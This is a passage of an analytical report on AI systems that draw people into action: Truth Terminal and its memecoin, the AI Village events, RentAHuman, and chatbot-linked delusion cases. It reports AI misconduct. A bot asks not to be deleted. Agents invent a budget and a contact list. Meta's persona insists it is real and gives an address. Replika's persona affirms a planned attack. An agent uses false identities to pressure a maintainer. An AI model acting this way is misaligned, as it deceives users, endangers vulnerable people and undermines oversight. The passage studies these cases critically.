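In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, talking to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to Dodge's profile of Ayrey (2025) on the news site Pirate Wires, about a third of some 9,000 conversations drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Anthropic later saw a similar drift when Claude Opus 4 talked to itself. In one conversation, the two copies invented a religion based on goatse, an obscene picture from early web shock sites. Ayrey then wrote a mock-academic paper about this "Goatse Gospel" with Claude as co-author.

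Ayrey made Truth Terminal by giving extra training to Llama, an open model from Meta. Accounts of the training material differ. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events from time-stamped posts, he used about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and the paper. Ayrey told Dodge that he had wanted a copy of himself, trained on his own chats with Claude, but had mistakenly filled the training data with messages that Claude had refused to answer. The result was a crude, attention-seeking, teenage version of himself.

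The bot posted by typing commands into a simulated computer terminal. It started on 17 June 2024 and first mentioned goatse on 8 July, in a reply to a user who had asked about "deep shitposts" three hours earlier. The reconstruction likens the three-week delay to that of a sleeper agent, a model that shows hidden behaviour only after a trigger. A simpler explanation is that the religion was in the training data and the user's question brought it up.

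### How much Ayrey chose

Some early reports described the bot as independent. Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* says the account is "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", although it also mentions human operators. Other reports contradict the claim of independence. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a newsletter timeline from October 2024, says the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* also says he reviewed posts and released only some of them. A correction that X users attached to a post on 20 October, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), says he curated and posted the bot's writing.

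Ayrey's description supports them. He told Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches, the different ways the model might continue a text, and follows the ones that lead to something new. He also told Pirate Wires that he did not let the bot post certain things.

Ayrey was therefore at least the bot's editor. Readers were responding mainly to the model if he published nearly everything, but also to his taste if he published only one draft in twenty. Selection alone can make a difference, as it did in the *Levers* experiments when a second model picked the replies. A log of the drafts Ayrey rejected would show how much of the bot's appeal came from him.

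### Andreessen's $50,000

According to The Information, Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, found it. Ayrey had posted a picture of what the bot said it would do with $5 million. On 8 July Andreessen posted "FREE Truth Terminal" and then began talking with it about money.

International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot replied by asking for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 to improve the model, and $20,000 to $30,000 as "financial security". It also suggested a small payment for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent 0.866 bitcoin, worth about $50,000.

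The Argentine news site MDZ reports in *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* that the bot had made up a wallet address, so Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post before the payment could be lost. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot could use the wallet at all. Whoever controlled it soon moved most of the money through several other wallets.

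The bot's messages evidently helped prompt the gift, since it asked for specific sums and got them. It is less clear what Andreessen believed he was paying for. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that he knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that the two men played up the story of an independent AI for their audience. That seems likely, because Ayrey owned the bot and could switch it off, but the joke still brought in $50,000.

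Andreessen's attention may have helped the account more than his money did. Dodge reports that it gained 8,000 followers in its first week online, but the profile says the account started in July, so Dodge's "first week" may have been the week of the gift. Blockworks counted 113,000 followers in October 2024, and the 2025 profile gives about 250,000, including a former head of GitHub and several internet celebrities. Nobody can say how many would have followed the account without Andreessen, but a bot with a few dozen readers had little chance of reaching a large audience by itself.

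### The coin of 10 October

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, and anyone can create one on websites such as pump.fun. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a memecoin's value depends largely on hype among small investors, and usually on the stories surrounding the joke.

The reconstruction gives the order of events that produced the coin Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT:

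| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, 10:11 pm | Truth Terminal | Posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus |
| By 11:17 pm | An anonymous pump.fun user | Created a coin with that name |
| 11:17 pm | A cryptocurrency enthusiast on X | Linked the new coin to Truth Terminal |
| 11 October, 1:16 am | Ayrey | Asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin |
| 1:28 am | Truth Terminal | Replied that it did |

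The time-stamped posts contradict The Information's report that the bot promoted the coin without any prompting from Ayrey, at least for the first endorsement. Squiffs adds that people who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it to draw attention to their investment. The bot later posted a formal endorsement calling the coin "a funny meme that has people excited".

The coin's value then rose very quickly. News reports usually give a coin's market capitalisation, which is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins. There are about a billion GOAT coins, so a price of $1.30 each gives a market capitalisation of $1.3 billion, although buyers paid in far less than that. Fortune (2024) gives the value at its peak and a month later, and the price tracker in Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* shows how much of that value remained in 2026.

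| Date | Market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 10 October 2024 | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| 15 October 2024 | $225 million | Protos |
| About ten days after launch | Over $500 million | The Information |
| Peak, November 2024 | $1.3 billion | Fortune |
| 19 December 2024 | $510 million | Fortune |
| 12 August 2026 | $13.8 million | Delta |

According to the reconstruction, an AI can manipulate markets. The endorsement probably helped, since the bot was the only reason to buy this coin over millions of others. But the coin was already on sale and linked to Truth Terminal more than two hours before the bot endorsed it. As *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) notes, pump.fun publishes every transaction, so a researcher could compare purchases just before and just after the endorsement at 1:28 am. Even a jump at that minute would show only the effect of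 an endorsement by a bot that Andreessen had made famous.

Human endorsements can have the same effect on a larger scale. Fortune (2024) reports that the memecoin Dogecoin reached a market capitalisation of $88 billion in May 2021, after Elon Musk promoted it several times. Ayrey may have moved GOAT's price too. Coinlive attributes a 31% rise in one day to a statement he made in early 2025. Traders look for any news that might attract other buyers, and they care little whether it comes from a person or a chatbot.

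### Followers and speculators

Suppose Tom bought a million GOAT coins for $4 at launch, when all the coins together were worth $4,000. By 15 October his coins would have been worth $225,000, and at the peak about $1.3 million. These figures ignore fees and the effect of his own trades on the price. If Anna had spent $1,000 on coins at the peak, they would have been worth about $10 by August 2026.

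Tom profits only if people like Anna buy after him, because pump.fun uses a formula that raises the coin's price with every purchase. This gives him a good reason to repost the bot's jokes, praise its gospel and tell everyone that an AI has founded a religion. He can do this without believing any of it or finding it funny, as long as he expects others to buy.

A rising price can also get many people to promote the same thing without an organiser. Nobody had to give GOAT's buyers tasks or set a time, because each gained by recruiting the next. Truth Terminal wrote the posts and prompted some of the purchases, but an anonymous trader made the coin, and its holders spread the news for their own reasons. Some agents have since paid people directly for tasks, which needs a budget, whereas GOAT's promoters were paid by later buyers.

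The traders also influenced the bot, and its apparent enthusiasm for a coin often began with someone who owned that coin. They wrote to it constantly, and Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he could choose from promoted a coin. Fans and scammers made thousands of coins in its honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping for a mention. It once posted about a coin because someone had threatened to throw the bot into a bath with a microwave.

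Some of the interest in Truth Terminal was financial even before GOAT. In July the bot told Andreessen that it planned a coin that only people who engaged with it enough could buy. Squiffs reports that users then began "farming" interactions, presumably to qualify, and that this activity steadily slowed until GOAT appeared. The slowdown may suggest that most of these users hadn't come for the jokes, though they could also have grown tired of them.

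The trading records could help separate the two groups. If researchers matched X accounts to wallets, they could check whether people stopped spreading the gospel once they sold. Those who carried on afterwards, or never owned any coins, would look much more like followers. It would also help to know how many people kept replying to the bot after the price collapsed, and whether any of them gave time or money to a project they could not profit from.

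Holding on to the coins is much weaker evidence of loyalty. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* listed about 75,900 holders when the coin had lost more than 98% of its peak value. Some may be loyal, but others may think the few dollars they have left aren't worth the trouble of selling. The count may also overstate the number of people, since one person can own several wallets.

Ayrey may be the most interesting candidate for a follower. He told Agnew that the bot's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. According to Dodge, the bot had written that it did not want to be deleted, and Ayrey gave it the X account so that it could plead its case publicly. If these accounts are right, the bot's writing helped to recruit the human intermediary on whom everything else depended. But Ayrey had built the bot from his own conversations as an experiment, and its success brought him fame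 and probably a good deal of money, so his testimony cannot show how much he would have done for it otherwise.

### What became of the money

A week after the endorsement, the bot's public wallet held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. Much of its wealth came from gifts. Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of all GOAT coins, which would have been worth about $4 million at the peak. The bot also held Fartcoin, which an unidentified person had made from one of its ideas. Fartcoin's market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

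According to Ayrey, a man in Australia hacked him, cheated buyers and gambled away the proceeds at online casinos. Ayrey later added a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges about cryptocurrency.

In early 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. The foundation can sign contracts through human custodians. He described it as a temporary guardianship until Truth Terminal could become "a sovereign, independent entity". CoinGape reports that he also assembled a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. People therefore controlled the money throughout, whatever the bot posted about its plans.

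Selling was difficult because a large sale on the open market could have crashed the price. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey sold the Fartcoin holdings privately, on the condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. CryptoRank reports a plan to keep the GOAT coins. If Ayrey and the bot still held the same 0.3% in August 2026, that share was worth about $41,000, less than Andreessen's original gift.

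### Denmark's Synthetic Party

The artist collective Computer Lars and the non-profit MindFuture Foundation founded the Synthetic Party in May 2022. Its figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars. According to Dataconomy (2022), the founders had trained it on the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970. They wanted it to speak for people who do not vote, and for small parties that never win a seat.

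Anyone could talk to Leader Lars on Discord, a chat platform, by starting a message with an exclamation mark. It understood English but replied in Danish. Asker Bryld Staunæs, the artist-researcher who created the party, said in Mezha's *The Danish political party named Synthetic Party is led by artificial intelligence* (2022) that people in Denmark and elsewhere were giving the chatbot new perspectives and new text as they chatted. In principle, then, supporters could influence their leader's views.

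Its answers were not very inspiring. Fortune (2022) reports that when users asked whether Denmark should support Russia or Ukraine, the chatbot replied that the party supported both. When asked how much taxes would have to rise to pay for one of its policies, it said this would depend on the economy. It told another user that Crimea belongs to the people who live there.

ForkLog reported that the party needed declarations of support from 20,182 voters to get onto the ballot and had four. Vice put the number at 11 by October 2022, shortly before the November election. A chatbot could not legally stand for office, so human members would have stood as candidates and represented it.

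The founders may not have minded much. *New Danish Political Party Runs AI Leader for Parliament* (2022) calls the campaign more of a stunt than a serious candidacy, and ForkLog describes the party as a mocking response to Denmark's many tiny parties. Staunæs told Vice that a central AI figurehead was not the priority. He criticised other AI candidates for presenting a machine as an objective authority, and wanted people to explore what they could do with AI.

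### Why one drew a crowd

Both projects were novel enough to get international press coverage, but novelty did not persuade many Danes to sign for the Synthetic Party. Truth Terminal offered onlookers more. Some people found it funny, a famous investor had talked to it in public, and from October 2024 strangers could hope to get rich by joining in. An artist collective and a non-profit backed the Synthetic Party, but people who signed for it earned nothing.

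Supporters of the two also had to do different things. Following Truth Terminal took one click from anywhere in the world, and buying GOAT took a little money and a cryptocurrency wallet. Only Danish voters could help the Synthetic Party, and they had to put their names to an organisation that many people would have taken for a joke. In the British petition trials, a short chat with a model was enough to win many extra signatures. But those models had instructions to get a signature and were talking to paid participants, whereas Leader Lars answered questions from whoever turned up.

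Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Truth Terminal also used a newer model and wrote in English, and Ayrey filtered its posts. GOAT's price might have risen as much with a duller bot, or Leader Lars might have collected thousands of signatures if a Danish celebrity had urged people to sign. The party's 11 signatures are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot cannot lead a party. Learning more would require a campaign whose organisers wanted to win and whose chatbot asked people for their support.

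## Agents that recruit people: the AI Village and RentAHuman

Truth Terminal and Leader Lars talked to whoever came to them, but an agent with an email account can go looking for people. Since April 2025, a public experiment called the AI Village has given agents goals that need human help, and the agents have tried three times to bring people together in a park or a hall. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents recruit people more directly by paying them.

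### How the AI Village works

The Village belongs to AI Digest, a research project that tracks what AI systems can do. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of it. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running for eight. They run on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents share a group chat.

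The agents work in the loop described earlier, and most of them see a new screenshot after each action. According to the AI Village FAQ, about every 40 actions an agent writes notes on what to keep, then starts afresh with only those notes. A false statement in the notes can therefore last for weeks. Agents can also lose true information by leaving it out, and some that stopped recording that they had a Twitter account never posted again.

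Staff set most of the goals and send perhaps one to four further messages a week. Until August 2025 anyone watching could also write in the group chat, and viewers helped, distracted and trolled the agents. Staff closed the chat to the public once the agents could manage without help. They also now require agents to get approval before contacting strangers, and give it only if the message offers the recipient substantial value. The Village therefore doesn't show how many people an unrestricted agent could reach by writing to everyone it can find.

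These agents did nearly all of their recruiting in writing, but they are not strictly text-only. Most can read screenshots, and at one event they spoke through text-to-speech software.

### A story reading in Dolores Park

In May 2025 the agents had just finished a charity fundraiser, and staff let them choose their next goal. They wanted to write an interactive story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, and the agents added a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. The goal therefore came from both the agents and people.

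The agents spent much of the next month looking for a venue. OpenAI's o3 led the search with a budget it had made up. In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, and the only venue that got as far as negotiations wanted $7,500. They then tried a library in Oakland, got no answer and decided they would have to telephone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked the project's staff to make the call, while o3 insisted it could make the call itself. A viewer offered to call, then pointed out that the library took bookings online. Staff eventually told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, and o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco.

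Next, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them the list had never existed.

Meanwhile, the agents were neglecting the real sign-ups. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), the public could not open a series of online forms because the agents had typed the links from memory. Viewers had to teach them to copy and paste. Two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 finally checked the form and found eight replies.

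Staff supplied someone to film the reading, but the agents had to find a person to run it. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. Sonnet had also posted a request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo answered it and got the job. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration.

In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo says she volunteered mostly out of curiosity, but also liked the idea of setting a precedent for people who respond in good faith to a harmless request from an AI. When she was slow to answer an email, the agents listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She admits that the phrase flattered her, though she doubts the agents intended it to.

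Schiavo received the slides less than an hour before the start. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection because the park has poor mobile reception. AI Digest counted 23 attendees. Most were people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, but one person said they had flown in from Texas. She read the story aloud and counted votes on how it should continue. When one choice led to a page that made no sense, she told the agents in the chat and they corrected the slides.

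The reading would not have happened without the agents' messages. They wrote the story, chose the date, advertised the event and told Schiavo what to do, so they were organisers in the sense set out earlier. It is less clear that their invitations drew the crowd. Some of the audience may have come because a friend was reading, and others to see an event that AI had organised. The same invitation from an unknown human writer might have drawn hardly anyone.

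The agents then planned a second gathering, with cake. Schiavo offered up to $100 for supplies, and Eleos offered $250. Schiavo also felt slightly more inclined to use Claude, because Sonnet had behaved like a good colleague while o3 was bossy. She gave the agents some time and goodwill, but she was far less loyal than the people who were still campaigning for GPT-4o eight months after its removal.

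### A park clean-up

In February 2026 the agents had five days to adopt a park and get it cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that they searched records of complaints to city authorities and chose two parks, Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park, where the story reading had taken place. Several agents filed formal requests for human helpers at both parks, but nobody responded. The agents also lost hours to a sign-up form whose owner they could not identify, and planned to advertise from Twitter accounts that turned out not to exist.

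The agents' most useful helper, Alice, came across the project online. Using the name bearsharktopus-dev, she offered to spread the word on Tumblr, a blogging site, where she wrote that people can know an AI is just a machine and still see it as a friend. She put together a group of four for the clean-up. Before it took place, she cleaned a park in Philadelphia and sent the agents photographs. One volunteer in San Francisco said the agents' article about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention.

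On the fourth day, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the documents for Devoe Park gave the address of a different park, three miles away. The agents corrected dozens of files. San Francisco's parks department then asked for three to four weeks' notice, so the agents decided to postpone the event there and concentrate on the Bronx.

By the Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores. The volunteers seem to have done some of the organising among themselves. Alice joked that the robots still had to work out that everyone was coming on Saturday at noon.

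It is unclear how many people turned up. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) reproduces a message from the following Monday in which staff told the agents that their clean-up events had happened over the weekend. Staff gave no head count and did not explain the plural "events", although the agents had postponed one of the two. The best-documented clean-up is Alice's own in Philadelphia, which no agent had asked for.

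### A showcase with a budget

The agents had much more support for their next event. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reproduces the instructions that staff gave them on 8 June 2026. The agents could hold any event that people could attend at a venue in San Francisco. They had a budget of $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. She could object to their ideas and suggest others, but her job was to carry out their plans.

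The agents settled on an evening of demonstrations and games. Schiavo offered them two venues, and they chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people. She signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, printed the materials, tested the equipment in the room and brought in two friends to help.

The agents made fewer basic mistakes than in 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it appeared on every flyer. Claude Fable 5 checked the plans from the point of view of a shy guest who would not ask for help, and found an activity where such a guest would have got stuck. Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US government order.

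More than 70 people replied that they would come, but only 15 attended. Agents greeted them through text-to-speech, but one took 69 seconds to respond to its cue because it was updating its notes, and another went silent twice. When a visitor held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as a piece of cloth or strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle. The guests seem to have enjoyed themselves anyway, and contributed 13 pieces to a shared display.

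### Comparing the three events

| | Story reading, June 2025 | Park clean-up, February 2026 | Showcase, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100 people | A clean park | As many people as possible |
| Agents' running time | 48 hours over 33 days | 20 hours over 5 days | 36 hours over 6 days |
| Known replies | 8, two days before | 13 | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | Not reported | 15 |
| Budget | None | None reported | $1,000 |
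| Human help | Staff ended the venue search and found someone to film; viewers fixed technical problems; a volunteer read the story | A volunteer spread the word and brought a group | An event organiser for a week, two of her friends, and AI Digest's newsletter |

Attendance fell from 23 in 2025 to 15 in 2026 although the agents became more capable, but almost everything else changed too, so the figures don't show a trend in how well agents can organise people. The first event had five weeks of preparation, a public chat full of helpful viewers and the novelty of being the first of its kind. The last had money and a professional, but less than a week of preparation. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. A fairer test would give a human team the same week, budget and mailing lists, and see whether more than 15 people came.

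Replies were also a poor guide to attendance. More people came to the reading than had signed up two days earlier, while most of those who replied to the showcase did not come. People can reply to a free event without committing to anything, so an agent that reports 70 sign-ups has not yet shown that it can get 70 people to attend.

Much of the detail about the clean-up and the showcase comes from AI Digest's online timeline, whose summaries were written by Claude models. AI Digest warns that the summaries may contain mistakes, and some details look doubtful. For example, the clean-up summary first attributes 260 litter complaints to Devoe Park, then quotes an agent that attributes them to the surrounding postal district. The timeline lists about 25 attendees at the story reading, while the staff's recap lists 23. The instructions from staff and Schiavo's account of the reading are stronger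 evidence.

### Limits of text and limits of competence

A capable person organising the story reading from another country, using only a keyboard, would also have needed someone in San Francisco to read aloud and count votes. They might also have had trouble reaching a library that ignores its email. But they would not have invented a budget or spent four days looking for a mailing list that did not exist. Most of the delay in 2025 came from errors like these, which better models can avoid without gaining a voice or a body.

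Even the telephone was less of a barrier than the agents thought. The library accepted bookings online, and AI Digest notes that the agents could in theory have connected text-to-speech software to an internet phone service. By 2026 staff had given them text-to-speech for the showcase, where they had trouble mostly with timing and with seeing the room.

Some websites also required a phone number or personal identification to open an account. At the story reading, the agents tried several delivery sites to get Schiavo a cheese pizza, but they had no credit card. A person limited to a keyboard and without a bank card would have had the same problem. Someone who gives an agent a card and an account removes these obstacles and becomes a human intermediary.

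The unanswered requests for park helpers are harder to interpret. The timeline's summary suggests that people respond better when they choose to take part than when an agent formally asks. But in 2025 Schiavo answered a direct request, and so did the two people Opus emailed. All three already had some interest in the experiment, which may have mattered more than whether an agent asked them.

### Donations and unanswered emails

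The Village's fundraising also depended on people who were already watching. In spring 2025 the agents raised $1,984 for two health charities in 38 days, according to AI Digest. A year later, newer agents tried again and raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says viewers were the main source of donations the first time but were less excited the second time. By then, viewers could no longer join in through the chat, and AI agents had become a familiar part of many people's work.

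The newer agents produced better material, including several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) presented the campaign as "an interesting experiment in AI coordination" in an appeal for Doctors Without Borders, but that may have appealed to people less by then. The agents also directed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds the year before.

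In the donation experiment described earlier, a model raised more than professional canvassers, but the researchers had recruited the participants and given them money to donate. The Village's agents had to find their own audience and often failed. In autumn 2025 they emailed more than 50 charities and other NGOs about a tool for people in poverty and got no replies. For a study of trust in AI, they collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had left out the differences they wanted to test.

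Failures like these usually go unreported, which makes the Village especially useful as evidence. But it has an audience of AI enthusiasts that an unknown agent would lack, so its successes may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

### Paying people through RentAHuman

An agent with money can hire people instead of searching for enthusiasts. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026. People list their skills and location, and agents can search the profiles and hire people through the site's API. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first tasks. One offered $100 for going to a crowded place and holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, and another involved collecting a parcel from a post office. The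 Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, because a single task could have hundreds. For example, one listing offered 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular location, and the rest could be done remotely.

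Some listings were for the kinds of tasks that had held up the Village's agents. One automated service posted seven tasks that each involved phoning a public library, confirming its opening hours and submitting the answer online. Another account advertised for someone to bring a cold drink and meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at a set time.

#### Who was hiring

Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 (32.7%) through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels. For 52 of these, the poster used an API key, which lets a program send requests to the site. The other 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

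The third of listings that were posted programmatically did not necessarily come from autonomous agents, because the channel shows how a listing reached the site but not who decided to post it. A shop owner who wants photographs of 20 rival shops could write a short script that posts all 20 tasks with an API key, without using a language model. She could also tell a chatbot connected through MCP to post them. Her listings would count as programmatic either way, although the idea was hers. An agent that operates a browser, as the Village's agents do, would count as a human visitor. The figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many listings agents decided to post on their own.

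Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, far faster than most people could write them. Some listings gave 127.0.0.1 as the address for sending results. That address always refers to the user's own computer, so a worker elsewhere could not have used it. Probably nobody read those listings before they were posted. These signs are good evidence that software posted the tasks, but a person could have instructed it to do so.

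Workers could not tell whether an AI had posted a job either. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Someone taking a job there therefore shows only that they were willing to do it for the money, not whether they would knowingly work for an AI.

#### How much work got done

RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, about 45 for every place on offer, but there is little record of completed work. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 tasks marked as completed, and 35 of those had no places recorded as filled. A poster could apparently mark a task as completed without hiring anyone.

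This doesn't prove that nobody did the work. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid. Other applicants may also have worked unpaid. The Ars Technica reporter spent two days trying to earn money on the site and made none.

The study's totals are inconsistent, so they give only a rough idea of how many places people filled. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places in one passage, which would be about 2.4% of the total, but a table gives a rate of 0.8%. They also report 50,953 applications in one passage and 29,953 in another. By any of these figures, applications far outnumbered hires.

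All of this evidence comes from the site's first three weeks, when many of the posters may have been trying it out or joking. Two listings offered about a million dollars. The evidence shows that people would sign up to work for an agent, but not that agents could reliably get them to do the work.

#### What money can buy

Hiring fifty people at the median price would cost $1,250. Getting fifty strangers to a park on a Saturday would probably cost more, because most of the cheap tasks could be done at home in a few minutes. At the $100 offered for holding a sign, it would cost $5,000. An agent with a wealthy backer could afford either amount; Truth Terminal received $50,000 from a single investor.

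Paid workers don't have to know the agent's aim. On RentAHuman they saw a description of their own task but not the plan behind it, so someone could split a project into harmless-looking errands and have people carry it out without realising they were acting together. Payment can therefore help with fraud as well as with harmless projects. Some listings asked people to create email accounts in bulk, and one offered $60 an hour to someone who would impersonate another person in job interviews.

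Agents can also try to get help by deception. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, who refused.

Volunteers put in extra effort that a $25 fee is unlikely to buy. Schiavo prepared for a bad connection that nobody had warned her about, and Alice recruited other people and cleaned a park on her own initiative. Both knew that AI agents were behind the request, and this was part of the appeal for them. An agent that hides that it is an AI would lose such volunteers. If it pays strangers instead, it still has to persuade them that the money will arrive.

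## Delusion cases and how common they are

The AI Village's agents had to find volunteers for an event, and RentAHuman's customers had to offer money. In a few documented cases, someone took a far greater risk after chatting with a persona that offered neither an event nor pay. One man set out to kill the Queen, and another left home at night although his whole family tried to stop him. Other causes were at work in both cases, so they don't show that a chatbot's words can make people do almost anything.

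### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, armed and masked in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped his weapon when the officer told him to. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, and Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023).

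Chail had joined Replika on 2 December, about three weeks before his arrest and almost a year before ChatGPT came out. The prosecutor read out messages between him and his companion, which he called Sarai, in court, and the Irish news site The Journal reported them. A few days after joining, Chail wrote that he was an assassin, and Sarai replied, "I'm impressed." When he asked whether it still loved him, it answered, "Absolutely I do." He later asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not think so. On 22 December he asked about acting earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

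Some of Sarai's other replies were less encouraging. When Chail wrote that he would probably die in achieving his purpose, Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. On 18 December it told him, "I'm a robot through and through", but a day later it wrote that their love was real. On Christmas Eve it replied that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. Most of the messages comforted or agreed with him, but they did not consistently push him towards the attack.

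Chail's plan predated his use of the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in India. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family, and he bought his weapon before he joined Replika. He was also lonely and depressed, had seen and heard imaginary companions since childhood, and had come to identify with the villains of *Star Wars*. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic, or out of touch with reality, by the day of the offence, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

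The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Two of them, on opposite sides of that question, thought the chatbot might have influenced him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, an expert for the prosecution, believed Chail could still recognise that he was talking to an AI, but thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

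Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered the message that his purpose was to live, and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted this. The account is Chail's own, given two months after his arrest, as is his statement that the hope of joining Sarai after death had been a large part of his motivation.

There is evidence that the chatbot, Sarai, encouraged a plan Chail already had, but not that it gave him the idea. It may have affected his resolve and timing, but nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it. In the terms set out earlier, Sarai was at most a prompter, and it may have prompted his surrender as well as his attempt.

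### Thongbue Wongbandue

The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes Thongbue Wongbandue's chat on Facebook Messenger with Big sis Billie, a persona created by Meta. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had no plan to travel until the chatbot suggested meeting.

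His first message was just the letter T. The chatbot, Billie, soon began to flirt with him, although he addressed it as a sister and wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When it said it had romantic feelings for him, he suggested that they meet first and see how it went. It offered to visit him that weekend, and he said he could come to it instead. He asked several times whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

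On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. His wife pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city, and his daughter phoned to try to talk him out of the trip. His wife then hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, and died three days later.

The causal link is stronger here than in Chail's case. The whole transcript is only about a thousand words long and contains both the invitation and the address, and his family knew of no other reason for the trip. Without those messages, he would almost certainly not have been running for a train that night, although his poor health made him easier to mislead and the fall was an accident.

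Meta's internal rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, and Billie's behaviour was not a one-off malfunction. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas were still doing both. Meta declined to comment on the death.

Wongbandue thought he was going to meet a woman, so he was not a follower of an AI. His case resembles a romance scam, although no scammer stood to gain from it. Besides the chatbot's messages, Billie's profile suggested that she was real, with a picture of a young woman and the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic accounts. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under her name. A longer warning stood at the top of the chat, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

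### A loop of agreement

Many researchers attribute chatbot-related delusions to a feedback loop. Suppose Owen tells a chatbot that he suspects a colleague is reading his email. The chatbot agrees that this sounds worrying and adds that the colleague's odd remark about Owen's holiday would fit the suspicion. Owen now has a piece of evidence he had not thought of himself.

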